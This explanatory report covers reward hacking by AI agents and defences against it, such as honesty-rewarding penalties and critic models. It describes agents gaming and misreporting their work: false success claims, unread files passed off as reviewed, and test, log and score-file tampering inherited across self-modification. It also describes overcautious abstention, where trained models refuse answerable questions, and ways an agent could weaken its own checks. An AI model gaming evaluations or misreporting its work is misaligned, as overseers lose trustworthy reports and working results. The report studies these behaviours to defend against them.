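# Anti-deception rewards and adversarial critics as defences against reward hacking in self-modifying agents

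## What is reward hacking, and what changes when an agent can modify itself?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the state of a task, takes an action such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result, and repeats. Developers train and select agents by scoring their work. The score is called the reward, and the evaluator that produces it can be a set of tests, a formula, a second model acting as judge, or a person. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it is meant to measure.

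The problem is older than today's agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that earns reward when an office is free of messes. The robot might clean, but it might also disable its own vision so that it finds no mess, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. The definition has barely changed since. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in measured performance with no matching rise in the intended objective.

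Suppose a program that returns the number of days in a month gets February wrong in leap years. An engineer asks an agent to fix it and scores the fix with two tests, which check that the program returns 28 for February 2023 and 29 for February 2024. The reward is 1 if both tests pass and 0 otherwise. These tests are a weak proxy for what the engineer wants, which is a program that works for every year.

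### Three ways to score without succeeding

The agent can exploit the gap in the tests by adding a line that returns 29 when the year is 2024 and changing nothing else. Both tests pass, but the program is still wrong for 2028. This failure is familiar in coding loops. *SpecBench* (2026) notes that a single edit can pass the unit tests and violate the intended specification. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a more extreme version, in which an automated search against a few visible checks produces lookup-table programs that pass all of them and fail completely on hidden inputs. The standard precaution is held-out evaluation, which means scoring on data or tests that the agent cannot see or influence. In this example, a hidden test for 2028 would expose the added line.

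Whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking sometimes depends on what the reward is meant to measure. Shah and Kathrotia also report that coding agents routinely search a repository's version history and recover the fix a human already wrote. This does no harm if an engineer only wants working code, but it is a hack if the engineer wants to know whether the agent can repair programs, because a copied fix doesn't show that it can.

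The agent can also misreport the result. For example, it might change nothing useful, or never run the tests, and still write that the bug is gone and everything passes. This is a false success claim, a report that wrongly states that work was done or passed its checks, whether or not the agent knew it was wrong. If the two tests alone set the reward, the claim has no effect on it. The claim can raise the reward when the evaluator gives weight to the report, as people and judge models often do. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that such an evaluator rewards the report and not the work. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a simulator that predicts what an agent's tools would return. The simulator learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, and its judge scores went up while its accuracy did not.

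The agent can also tamper with the evidence. It can change the second test's expected answer for February 2024 to 28, or leave the tests alone and edit the log so that a failed run reads as a pass. Shah and Kathrotia draw on earlier audits in which self-improving agents weakened test assertions, suppressed error codes and edited scoring scripts they could access. Other audits found that agents in commercial coding tools could modify or delete their own execution logs.

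The two defences cover these routes unevenly. An anti-deception reward gives a false claim of success a lower reward than an honest report of failure. Without it, an agent that has failed the repair gets 0 for admitting it. If the agent bluffs, it gets either 0 from the tests or 1 from a judge that accepts the claim, so bluffing never lowers its reward. The extra term changes that, which makes it best suited to false reports. It does little against the special line for 2024, because "both tests pass" is true. It applies there only if the agent also claims that the program now works and something else establishes that it doesn't. The term is even weaker against tampering, because it needs a record to compare the claim with, and an agent that has rewritten the log has made the two agree.

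A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work or report. Some papers call it an auditor, a reviewer or a monitor. An adversarial critic is rewarded for exposing the agent's failures, and developers often train it against the agent. In principle, a critic can detect reward hacking by all three routes. It can read the special line and try 2028, search the transcript for a test run that never happened, or compare the edited test file with the original. These checks depend on access, because a critic that receives only the final report has little evidence to examine, and the agent may have altered any log it controls.

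The detection rate of such a check is the share of false claims or tampering edits it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest claims or benign edits it wrongly flags. Both rates are needed to judge a check, because a critic that objects to every edit has a perfect detection rate but also flags every benign edit.

"Deception" here means a false report, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. Yang and colleagues give an example from real development work. A user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added calls to set them up. It said the tables would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found only when challenged that its routine threw away every block of database commands, because each block began with a comment. The agent did change the code, but its claim to have fixed the problem was false, and it could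 have made that claim without planning to mislead anyone.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define overclaiming with the same neutrality in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. An agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts, regardless of its intent or whether the task succeeded. An agent that repairs the February bug perfectly therefore overclaims if it says it ran tests that it never ran, while an agent that fails doesn't overclaim if it admits the failure. The advantage of this definition is that anyone with the transcript can check whether the agent ran the tests, whereas nobody can determine its motive that way. The disadvantage is that it groups careless false claims with calculated ones, though the two may well need different remedies.

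### Editing the harness and updating the weights

A self-modifying agent edits its own harness or takes part in training its own weights, and keeps the changes. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. The harness is the code around the model: prompts, tools, memory, control flow and logging. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which it calls the scaffold. Self-improvement can change either one while the other stays fixed. Changing θ is slow and expensive, but the effects are stable and spread across everything the model does. Changing Σ is usually faster and easier to reverse.

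Editing the harness alone can greatly change an agent's performance. Shah and Kathrotia froze the weights of Gemini 3.8 Flash and gave it a 142-line harness, with which it solved 2 of 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks. After an automated search revised the harness, it solved 16. The sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

When developers train weights, the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, so a penalty for bluffing changes the model itself. When the weights are frozen, the model learns nothing from the score, which only determines which version of the harness is kept. An anti-deception reward is then one more term in that score. An engineer can read a harness edit and delete the changed lines, but can't do the same for a habit of bluffing in the weights. Most experiments on penalties train weights and most experiments on self-editing freeze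 them, so results from one kind of experiment are only suggestive for the other.

For an agent that edits its harness, the self-improvement loop runs as follows:

1. Propose a change. The agent, or a separate model, reads the logs of earlier failures and edits the harness. If the repair agent keeps stopping before it has run any tests, the edit might block it from finishing until it does.
2. Run the changed agent on a batch of repair tasks.
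3. Score the results with the evaluator and record the score.
4. Keep the new version as a starting point for further changes, or discard it. Some systems store many versions in an archive and branch from any of them.

Shah and Kathrotia discarded a proposed edit that raised the limit on their agent's turns from 12 to 18. The score on the development tasks jumped, but the score on a separate validation set fell and the running cost exceeded its cap. They kept another edit that stops the agent from finishing unless the changed files compile and a test run succeeds. With all the accepted edits, the share of runs that ended without verification on 20 tasks from an unfamiliar code repository fell from 15% to zero, so self-modification can make false success claims rarer as well as more common.

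Weight training follows a similar cycle, with a training update in place of the code edit. The agent attempts tasks, the evaluator scores the attempts, and the next round starts from the updated weights.

### From proof to measured score

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an earlier form of this loop with a much stricter condition for accepting changes. The program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial code contains a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program itself and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. The searcher tests pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a rewrite now yields higher utility than keeping the current code. The machine then switches to the new code, which may also replace the searcher.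 Keeping the current code includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than continuing to search.

This rigour means that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, which for a real agent is almost all of them. Nobody can prove, for example, that a new search tool will help a language model repair programs. Current systems therefore use a measured score instead of a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on coding benchmarks.

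Replacing proofs with benchmark scores makes reward hacking much easier. Schmidhuber's machine can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect theorem. A benchmark score is a number in a file, which an agent might be able to edit, and it covers only the tasks that somebody ran. Even a proof is not a complete safeguard, because it concerns the utility function as written and would not catch a badly chosen reward.

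Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, showed how a measure of merit can be gamed. It searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding other rules. Each concept had a slot for its creator's name, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. One rule, according to LessWrong's entry on the program, inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules, which would cause the program to use it more often. Lenat checked the program in the mornings and sometimes removed errors and unpromising rules by hand. In their review of this history, Ren and colleagues stress how heavily EURISKO's success depended on its user as the outside evaluator.

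### What the loop adds

A cheat in a single repair task affects only that task, but in a self-modification loop, a cheat that wins once becomes part of the code that later versions build on. Suppose the repair agent's harness includes the line that writes its success rate to a results file, and the loop reads that file to decide which version to keep. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) shows an edit of this kind, in which two lines inside a mostly benign change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. That version wins, and its descendants inherit the two lines. They all score 1.0 whether or not they repair anything, so selection no longer separates better versions from worse ones.

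Repetition also makes a rare cheat likely to appear at least once. If each proposed change independently had a 1% chance of containing a cheat like this, a run of 80 changes would have about a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^80). A loop that keeps the version with the highest recorded score would then tend to keep the cheat.

There is some evidence that later versions of an agent inherit tampering from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues used the model GPT-5.6 Luna to audit the published records of several self-improving systems. In the two with the longest runs, some of the tampering it flagged had entered within the first ten iterations and was still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100. These findings are unconfirmed. In a test with planted edits, the auditor had a detection rate of 74.9% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%, which could produce several false alarms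 over dozens of iterations. The study's definition of tampering also ignores intent and whether the change helped the version that carried it, so some of the inherited edits may be sloppy record-keeping that gave no advantage.

The damage an inherited edit can do depends on how much of the improvement loop the agent can edit. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent can edit even the procedure that proposes changes. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, mainly distinguish systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator from systems that also alter their own criteria for improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the fixed kind. If the evaluator can change too, a score might rise because the agent improved or because the evaluator became more lenient. To tell which, developers need an anchor, a fixed set of trusted labels they can test the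 evaluator against. For the repair agent, the anchor could be two hundred old repairs that engineers have already marked as working or broken. If a new judge model gets more of those wrong than the old one did, it is a worse judge, even if it gives the agent higher scores.

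## How often do agents report success they have not achieved?

On long tasks, agents often report more success than they have achieved. In an experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents left part of their assigned reading undone in about two thirds of runs. In four out of five of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of agents' reports from real development work. The two studies used different tasks and counted different things, so their figures aren't estimates of the same rate.

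### Reviews with unread files

Smyth and colleagues gave agents five review jobs. Two were to turn a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a planning brief and to vet 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. The other three were to audit the security of 100 code files, review the infrastructure code in another 100, and decide whether a payments service of 221 files was ready for release. The prompts didn't pressure the agents to mislead anyone, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. Each job fitted within the amount of text the commercial models can take in at once, so that limit doesn't explain why they left files unread. The researchers couldn't rule it out for the open-weight models.

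To check the reports, the researchers used a program that searched each transcript for lines that appear in only one file. If such a line had reached the agent, or a helper agent it had launched, the program counted that file as opened. This test is generous because an agent gets credit for a whole file after seeing a single line. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of unopened files and recorded whether the agent claimed a complete review, left the gap unmentioned or admitted it. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each incomplete review, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases.

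The experiment covered twelve models and 1,140 runs. The table shows the share of runs with at least one unopened file and how the agents reported those incomplete reviews. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
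| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
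| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs, then reported that it had read all of them in full. By contrast, in another run of the same job, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap. GPT-5.6-terra wrote in its release review that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it didn't mention that it hadn't opened 85 of them.

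Grok-4.6 usually did not say when its review was incomplete, and its incomplete reviews misled the reader about as often as those of Claude Fable 5. Counting only explicit false claims would miss these omissions and make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest model by far.

Misleading reports can hide serious problems. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as a payments function that checked permission for only the first account in a batch. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew the review was partial.

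The evidence on difficulty and tedium is indirect because the experiment never made a job harder while holding everything else constant. During design, simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the researchers built larger ones with evidence spread across many files. The rates therefore describe demanding reviews and may be much higher than in everyday use. When a review was incomplete, the amount left unread seemed to matter little. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

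Smyth and colleagues also tested whether sharing the work helps. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, they required half the agents to use helper agents and forbade the other half from using them. Helpers reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183. The share of incomplete reviews that were reported misleadingly rose from 81% to 94%. It isn't clear that helpers made agents less honest, because the reviews left incomplete despite helpers may come from a different mix of models and jobs.

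### Passing tests and unmet goals

Yang and colleagues studied agents' reports from ordinary work, using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public code repositories. They sampled 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each, and kept 435 reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the record of the work before it, and another verified the results. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

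Of the 435 reports, 162 contained at least one unfaithful claim and 100 contained more than one. The true share could be higher, because the count excludes claims that couldn't be settled. But a long, mostly accurate report counts among the 162 even if only one of its claims is unfaithful. The developers also chose to share their logs, so they may not be typical.

To find out what agents get wrong, the authors examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fell into more than one category:

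- Overstated success made up 69%. These claims announced complete work or working behaviour that the record didn't establish.
- Misreported observations made up 13%, such as a wrong count or a wrong test result.
- Faulty technical explanations made up 12%, such as a guess about the cause of a bug presented as fact.
- Misattributed evidence made up 8%, such as crediting an edit to the wrong part of a program.

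These proportions describe errors that somebody noticed. Mistakes that users never caught could be of a different mix.

In several cases, the tests passed but the agent hadn't achieved what it reported. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the changes never reached the pull request the user wanted updated. Another agent had to ensure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. It reported that all tasks were complete after two tests of the indexes passed, but for some existing tables the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes existed. A third agent saw a plugin start in 19 milliseconds in a test with a simulated client and assured the user that it should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

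An evaluator that looked only at the tests would have accepted all three reports.

A visible check can become a worse measure of success when an agent spends many steps trying to pass it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), measured this effect on two kinds of task. Its agents repeatedly edited a program and kept the versions with good visible scores. Self-modifying agents go through the same kind of loop, except that the program they edit is their own harness.

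The first kind of task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers then measured the speed of a full model training run that used the kernel. They counted reward hacking when the kernel became faster by itself but training didn't speed up or the hidden evaluation failed. This happened in 73.8% of optimisation runs across 43 tasks. The second kind was to improve algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, and the hidden score came from the full set. In 46.8% of runs across 10 tasks, the agent improved the visible score but not the hidden one.

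More optimisation made the kernel results less trustworthy. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Asking the model to review its own history for signs of reward hacking gave mixed results. When it did so after each new best score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithms. There were only ten algorithm tasks, so that rise may be partly noise.

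Much of this is probably not cheating in the everyday sense, because a kernel can run faster in isolation yet make no difference to training.

*SpecBench*, a later benchmark by the same researchers at Weco AI, supports this reading. Agents built 30 programs, and the hidden tests combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. When the researchers inspected the programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, a program's parts worked separately but not together. For this reason, one database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

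Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew with task length, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Program size predicted the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21).

One of the rare exploits shows that selection can favour cheating over a real solution. An agent that was supposed to build a compiler wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, the agent stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search discarded the real compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

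### Why a false claim might pay

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training itself may teach agents to overclaim. Suppose a grader scores reviews of the 240 proofs by reading the final report and doesn't check which files the agent opened. The grader then has a reason to mark down an agent that admits it left 40 proofs unread, but not one that claims to have read them all. Developers who train a model on such scores reward the appearance of completion and may penalise disclosure. The incentive to overclaim should be strongest on tedious work, because reading another hundred proofs takes far more effort than claiming to have read them.

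The study did not test this explanation, because it measured finished models and did not vary how they were trained. It also offers an alternative in which the grader made no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough, models might always have done the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. The difference would appear only on longer jobs. Developers would need graders with better evidence if the first explanation is right, and training tasks that take a lot of effort to finish if the second is right.

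OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a similar account of its earlier reasoning model o3, which sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks it hadn't, or invented past experiences. OpenAI suggests that models may learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because attempts that look successful earn a high reward. When OpenAI tested o3 on tasks with something essential missing or broken, the model gave deceptive answers in 47% of coding tasks with an obstacle, 61% of browsing tasks with broken tools and 87% of questions about an image that wasn't there. Honest success was difficult or impossible in these tests, so the rates are little guide to how o3 behaves in ordinary work.

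These results don't establish the cause either. OpenAI also mentions deceptive text in the pretraining data as a possible source. Its next reasoning model, which it rewarded for admitting failure on such tasks, had lower rates in all three tests. This fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reaches the same diagnosis from his experience as a user. He describes "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He found that on large tasks, models often skip the harder parts, give a long list of what they have done and claim to be finished. He suspects that the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. He attributes most of the behaviour to a mix of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't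 think the models are carrying out a plan to deceive. Most of his evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult work, and he expects fewer problems when a person works closely with an agent on routine programming. Models might also sometimes stop early for a simpler reason, such as a training penalty for long answers.

The grading explanation is plausible and fits the high rates on long or impossible tasks. But none of this evidence comes from an experiment that changes only what the grader can see and then measures how often the trained model overclaims. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the task, a practical precaution that doesn't depend on whether the explanation is correct.

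### Invention, omission and honest error

A report can be misleading in different ways. If the agent repairing the February bug never runs the two tests but says that they passed, it has invented a result. If it runs only the 2023 test and reports that "testing went well", it has omitted something the engineer needs to know. If it runs both tests, sees them pass and concludes that the program works for every leap year, it may have made an honest error.

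Smyth and colleagues' method can distinguish explicit false claims from omissions, although their judge model was least consistent on this distinction. The method can't show whether a false claim was invented or an honest error. An agent that opened one proof and claims to have read 240 is unlikely to have miscounted. But Claude Opus 5 may have lost track when it opened 175 of 221 files in one release review and said it had read them all.

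Yang and colleagues checked agents' statements, so their 37% doesn't include reports that merely omitted a gap. Their categories give some clues about how false claims arose. In 13 of the 339 admitted problems, the agent misstated what it had done or when, which is closest to invention. In another 56, it treated a real edit or a narrow check as proof that something worked, which looks more like bad reasoning. But the record of an agent's actions can't show whether it recognised that its evidence was weak. The ICLR workshop study can't distinguish between omission, invention and bad reasoning, because it compared scores and didn't examine what agents said about them.

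When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The model could therefore recognise that its work was incomplete when asked, which makes an honest error less likely in those cases. This doesn't show that the model had recognised it when it wrote the report.

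## How can a reward penalise false claims of success?

An anti-deception reward needs a way to check whether a report is true, and it must give the agent a higher expected reward for admitting failure than for falsely claiming success. Building the check is mostly an engineering problem. The sizes of the rewards follow from a short calculation, which also shows that a heavy penalty for false claims is a poor substitute for a good check.

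### From a report to a score

Suppose the agent repairing the February bug reports that it has fixed the leap-year calculation, run both tests and seen them pass. The grader first splits the report into claims it can check one by one: the agent changed the calculation, it ran two tests, both passed, and the program now handles leap years. If the grader gave the whole report a single verdict, it would treat a report with one loose phrase the same as one that was entirely made up.

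Yang and colleagues built a detector of this kind, called FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and the record of the preceding work. The model picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the record, and returns its judgments with the evidence for each. On 419 reports from real development work, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93%. This measure combines missed cases and false alarms, and gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, so telling a model which kinds of error to look for seems to help.

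The grader should check each claim against evidence that the agent didn't write. To check that the agent ran the tests, it could use a command log that the harness keeps where the agent can't access it. To check the result, it can rerun the original tests on a clean copy of the program, and to check that the program handles leap years in general, it can add the hidden test for 2028. The wording of the agent's report is poor evidence. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which judge models looking for false success claims gave too much weight to confident language. The best of those judges ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

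Some claims will remain undecided, perhaps because the log is missing or the test no longer runs. Penalising them would be unfair, but the grader shouldn't reward them as successes either. Su (2026) explains why with a simple economic model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*. If an agent earns any bonus for claiming success and nobody verifies the claim, it maximises its reward by always claiming success. With verification, rewarding true reports also rewards honest ones, although according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), this fails if the agent learns to predict the evaluator's mistakes.

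The agent's report is then scored separately from the task. If the agent fails the repair and says so, it gets no marks for the repair but full marks for the report. With a single combined score, the failed repair would lower the reward for reporting honestly, and developers couldn't tell whether training had improved the agent's work or only its reporting.

Finally, the developers set the payments. An honest report of failure has to earn more than a lie that the check catches. *RLVP* (2026) offers four tests for a penalty of this general kind:

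- It should target a concrete action that a program can verify.
- The task's outcome should remain the main source of reward.
- The compliant alternative should earn credit of its own.
- The agent should be able to find that alternative early in training, and should not be able to game it easily.

In its experiments, adding a verifiable penalty cut destructive actions to a sixth of the level seen with training on outcomes alone. The agent also issued more productive commands, so the drop didn't come from inactivity. When an agent reports on its work, the compliant alternative to falsely claiming success is to admit failure. Any agent can find that option, but credit for it is easy to game, because an agent could give up immediately and collect it.

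### When lying stops paying

Consider an agent that has failed and knows it. If it admits the failure, it receives h. If it claims success, the check catches it with probability q, the detection rate, and it loses P. Otherwise it receives R, the same reward as for a real success. On average, lying earns

(1 − q)R − qP.

Lying doesn't pay if this is less than h. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

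P > ((1 − q)R − h) / q.

If an accepted claim of success earns R = 1 and an honest report of failure earns h = 0, a check that catches one false claim in five needs a penalty above 4 to make false claims earn less on average than honest reports. A check that catches one in twenty needs a penalty above 19.

Honest agents also sometimes incur this penalty, because the check flags some true claims. With a false-positive rate f, a true claim earns (1 − f)R − fP on average. If R = 1 and f = 0.06, the average is 0.70 when P is 4 and −0.20 when P is 19. Under the larger penalty, an agent that has repaired the program earns more by saying that it hasn't.

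No penalty can make a check with q = 0.05 and f = 0.06 useful, because it flags true claims slightly more often than false ones. To deter lies, the penalty P must be above (R − h)/q − R. For a true claim to earn more than a report of failure, P must be below (R − h)/f − R. Both conditions can hold only if q is greater than f. With R = 1, h = 0, q = 0.2 and f = 0.06, any penalty between 4 and about 15.7 meets both.

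The table shows the effects of improving the check or increasing the reward for honesty. Each row uses the smallest penalty that removes the gain from lying, with R = 1 and f = 0.06.

| Detection rate q | Pay for honest failure h | Penalty P | Average pay for a true claim | Advantage over reporting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 19 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
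| 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Suppose a developer starts with q = 0.2, P = 1.5 and h = 0, so that lying brings an average reward of 0.5. Raising P to 4 or h to 0.5 would make the average reward for lying equal to the reward for admitting failure. Raising h gives true claims a higher average reward than raising P does, and an agent that the check wrongly accuses loses 1.5 instead of 4. But it also cuts the advantage of succeeding over admitting failure from 0.70 to 0.35, so the agent has less reason to do the work. When lying and admitting failure bring the same average reward, this advantage is (R − h)(1 − f/q). It shrinks as h rises and grows as q rises, so a better check is the best of the three changes if one is feasible.

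The penalty can be mild if the check is good. If a check on reports performed as well as Wang and colleagues' auditor did on planted tampering edits, a penalty of about 0.34 would be enough, and a true claim would still earn a reward of about 0.92.

The calculation holds q fixed, but training could lower it by teaching the agent to write lies that the check misses. A self-modifying agent could also lower it by editing the check.

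### Over-hedging

Agents often don't know whether they have succeeded, and in those cases a penalty for false claims penalises being wrong. With q = 0.2, f = 0.06 and h = 0, a penalty of P = 4 makes a false claim worth zero on average, so an agent with even a small chance of success does better on average by claiming success. Raising P to about 6.7 makes claims worthwhile only when the agent is at least 50% sure, and raising it to 10 lifts that threshold to 78%. An agent that is 75% sure of each of a hundred repairs would then report failure on all of them, although about 75 work. This is over-hedging, which means reporting failure or doubt about work that is sound.

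Training can overshoot much further than this arithmetic suggests. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) studies models that answer factual questions. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and declining to answer earns 0. A model that maximised its expected reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 80% for λ = 4.

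The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 test questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. The model hadn't lost the knowledge, because it was still right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

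This happened because the model had learned one general tendency to answer or decline, and applied it to every question. Answering hard questions lost points on average, so training made the model less likely to answer easy ones too. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. Developers normally use a term called a KL anchor to keep a trained model close to its original behaviour, but the anchor weakened along with the reward signal as answers became rare. The average reward rose towards zero throughout, so a developer who watched only that curve would have seen steady improvement. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed in the same way in its single run and recovered only after about 6,000 steps.

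A repair agent could collapse in the same way if it learned from hard repairs that claiming success tends to lose reward, and then reported failure on easy ones too. These experiments used short factual questions, so they don't show how likely that is. The collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average, which was true of the training mixture. An agent that succeeds at most of its training tasks might therefore avoid the problem.

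*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" under rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and refusals. Refusing earns the highest reward in these groups, so the model learns to refuse before it has found any correct answers. Once every attempt in a group is a refusal, they all earn the same reward and the model can't learn from them.

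A larger penalty may not have the intended effect. GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question, then divides by the spread of those rewards. Che and colleagues show that once answers are rare, this division removes the effect of the penalty's size, so any λ acts like 1. If the same happened to a penalty on success claims, raising P from 4 to 19 would change nothing. With an effective penalty of 1 and h = 0, the check would have to catch more than half of false claims to deter them.

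Developers can also penalise unnecessary refusals. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that received no penalty for declining answerable questions became much more cautious, and its accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. Penalising wrongful refusals restored most of the balance between answering and declining, and a penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5. A reward could similarly penalise an agent for reporting failure when the evidence shows that the repair works.

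Another remedy is not to penalise reports that look only slightly suspicious. *hacktrace* (2026) tested this on generated code, using a penalty that grew with a detector's score for cheating. Applying the penalty to all scores left honest passes at 6.2% late in training. With scores below 0.5 exempted, honest passes stayed at 17.1%, though 5.2% of the output was still cheating. The exemption protects honest code with a slightly raised score, but it also protects cheating code that scores below 0.5.

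Che and colleagues propose a more thorough change, in which the model always answers and reports its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. It receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward, based on the Brier score, is highest on average when the confidence matches the true chance of being right. Developers decide only after training how confident the model must be before users see its answer. A repair agent trained this way would always submit its best repair with an estimate of the chance that the repair passes hidden tests.

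The Brier score alone can give an agent more reward for failing on purpose than for trying. An agent with a 40% chance of success that reports 0.4 earns 0.76 on average, but if it spoils the repair and reports 0, it earns 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers, weighted above 1. With a weight of 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 on average and the spoiled one still earns 1. In their experiments with the 1.5B model, the combined reward raised the share of questions the model answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state and didn't test confidence stated in words, which is what an agent's report would contain.

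### How much to pay for an honest answer

Some false claims are impossible to catch. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still have a bug. If q = 0, the penalty never applies, and the deterrence condition reduces to h > R, which means the reward for an honest answer must be higher than the reward for a bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a version of this condition by training small language models. In one task, the model judged whether a Python function was correct. If it called the function correct, it received a reward of b without any check. If it called the function buggy, it received a reward of r only if it supplied an input that made the function fail. When the function was buggy, bluffing by calling it correct always earned b, while an honest attempt earned pr on average, where p was the model's probability of finding a failing input.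 Honesty should therefore survive when pr/b is above 1.

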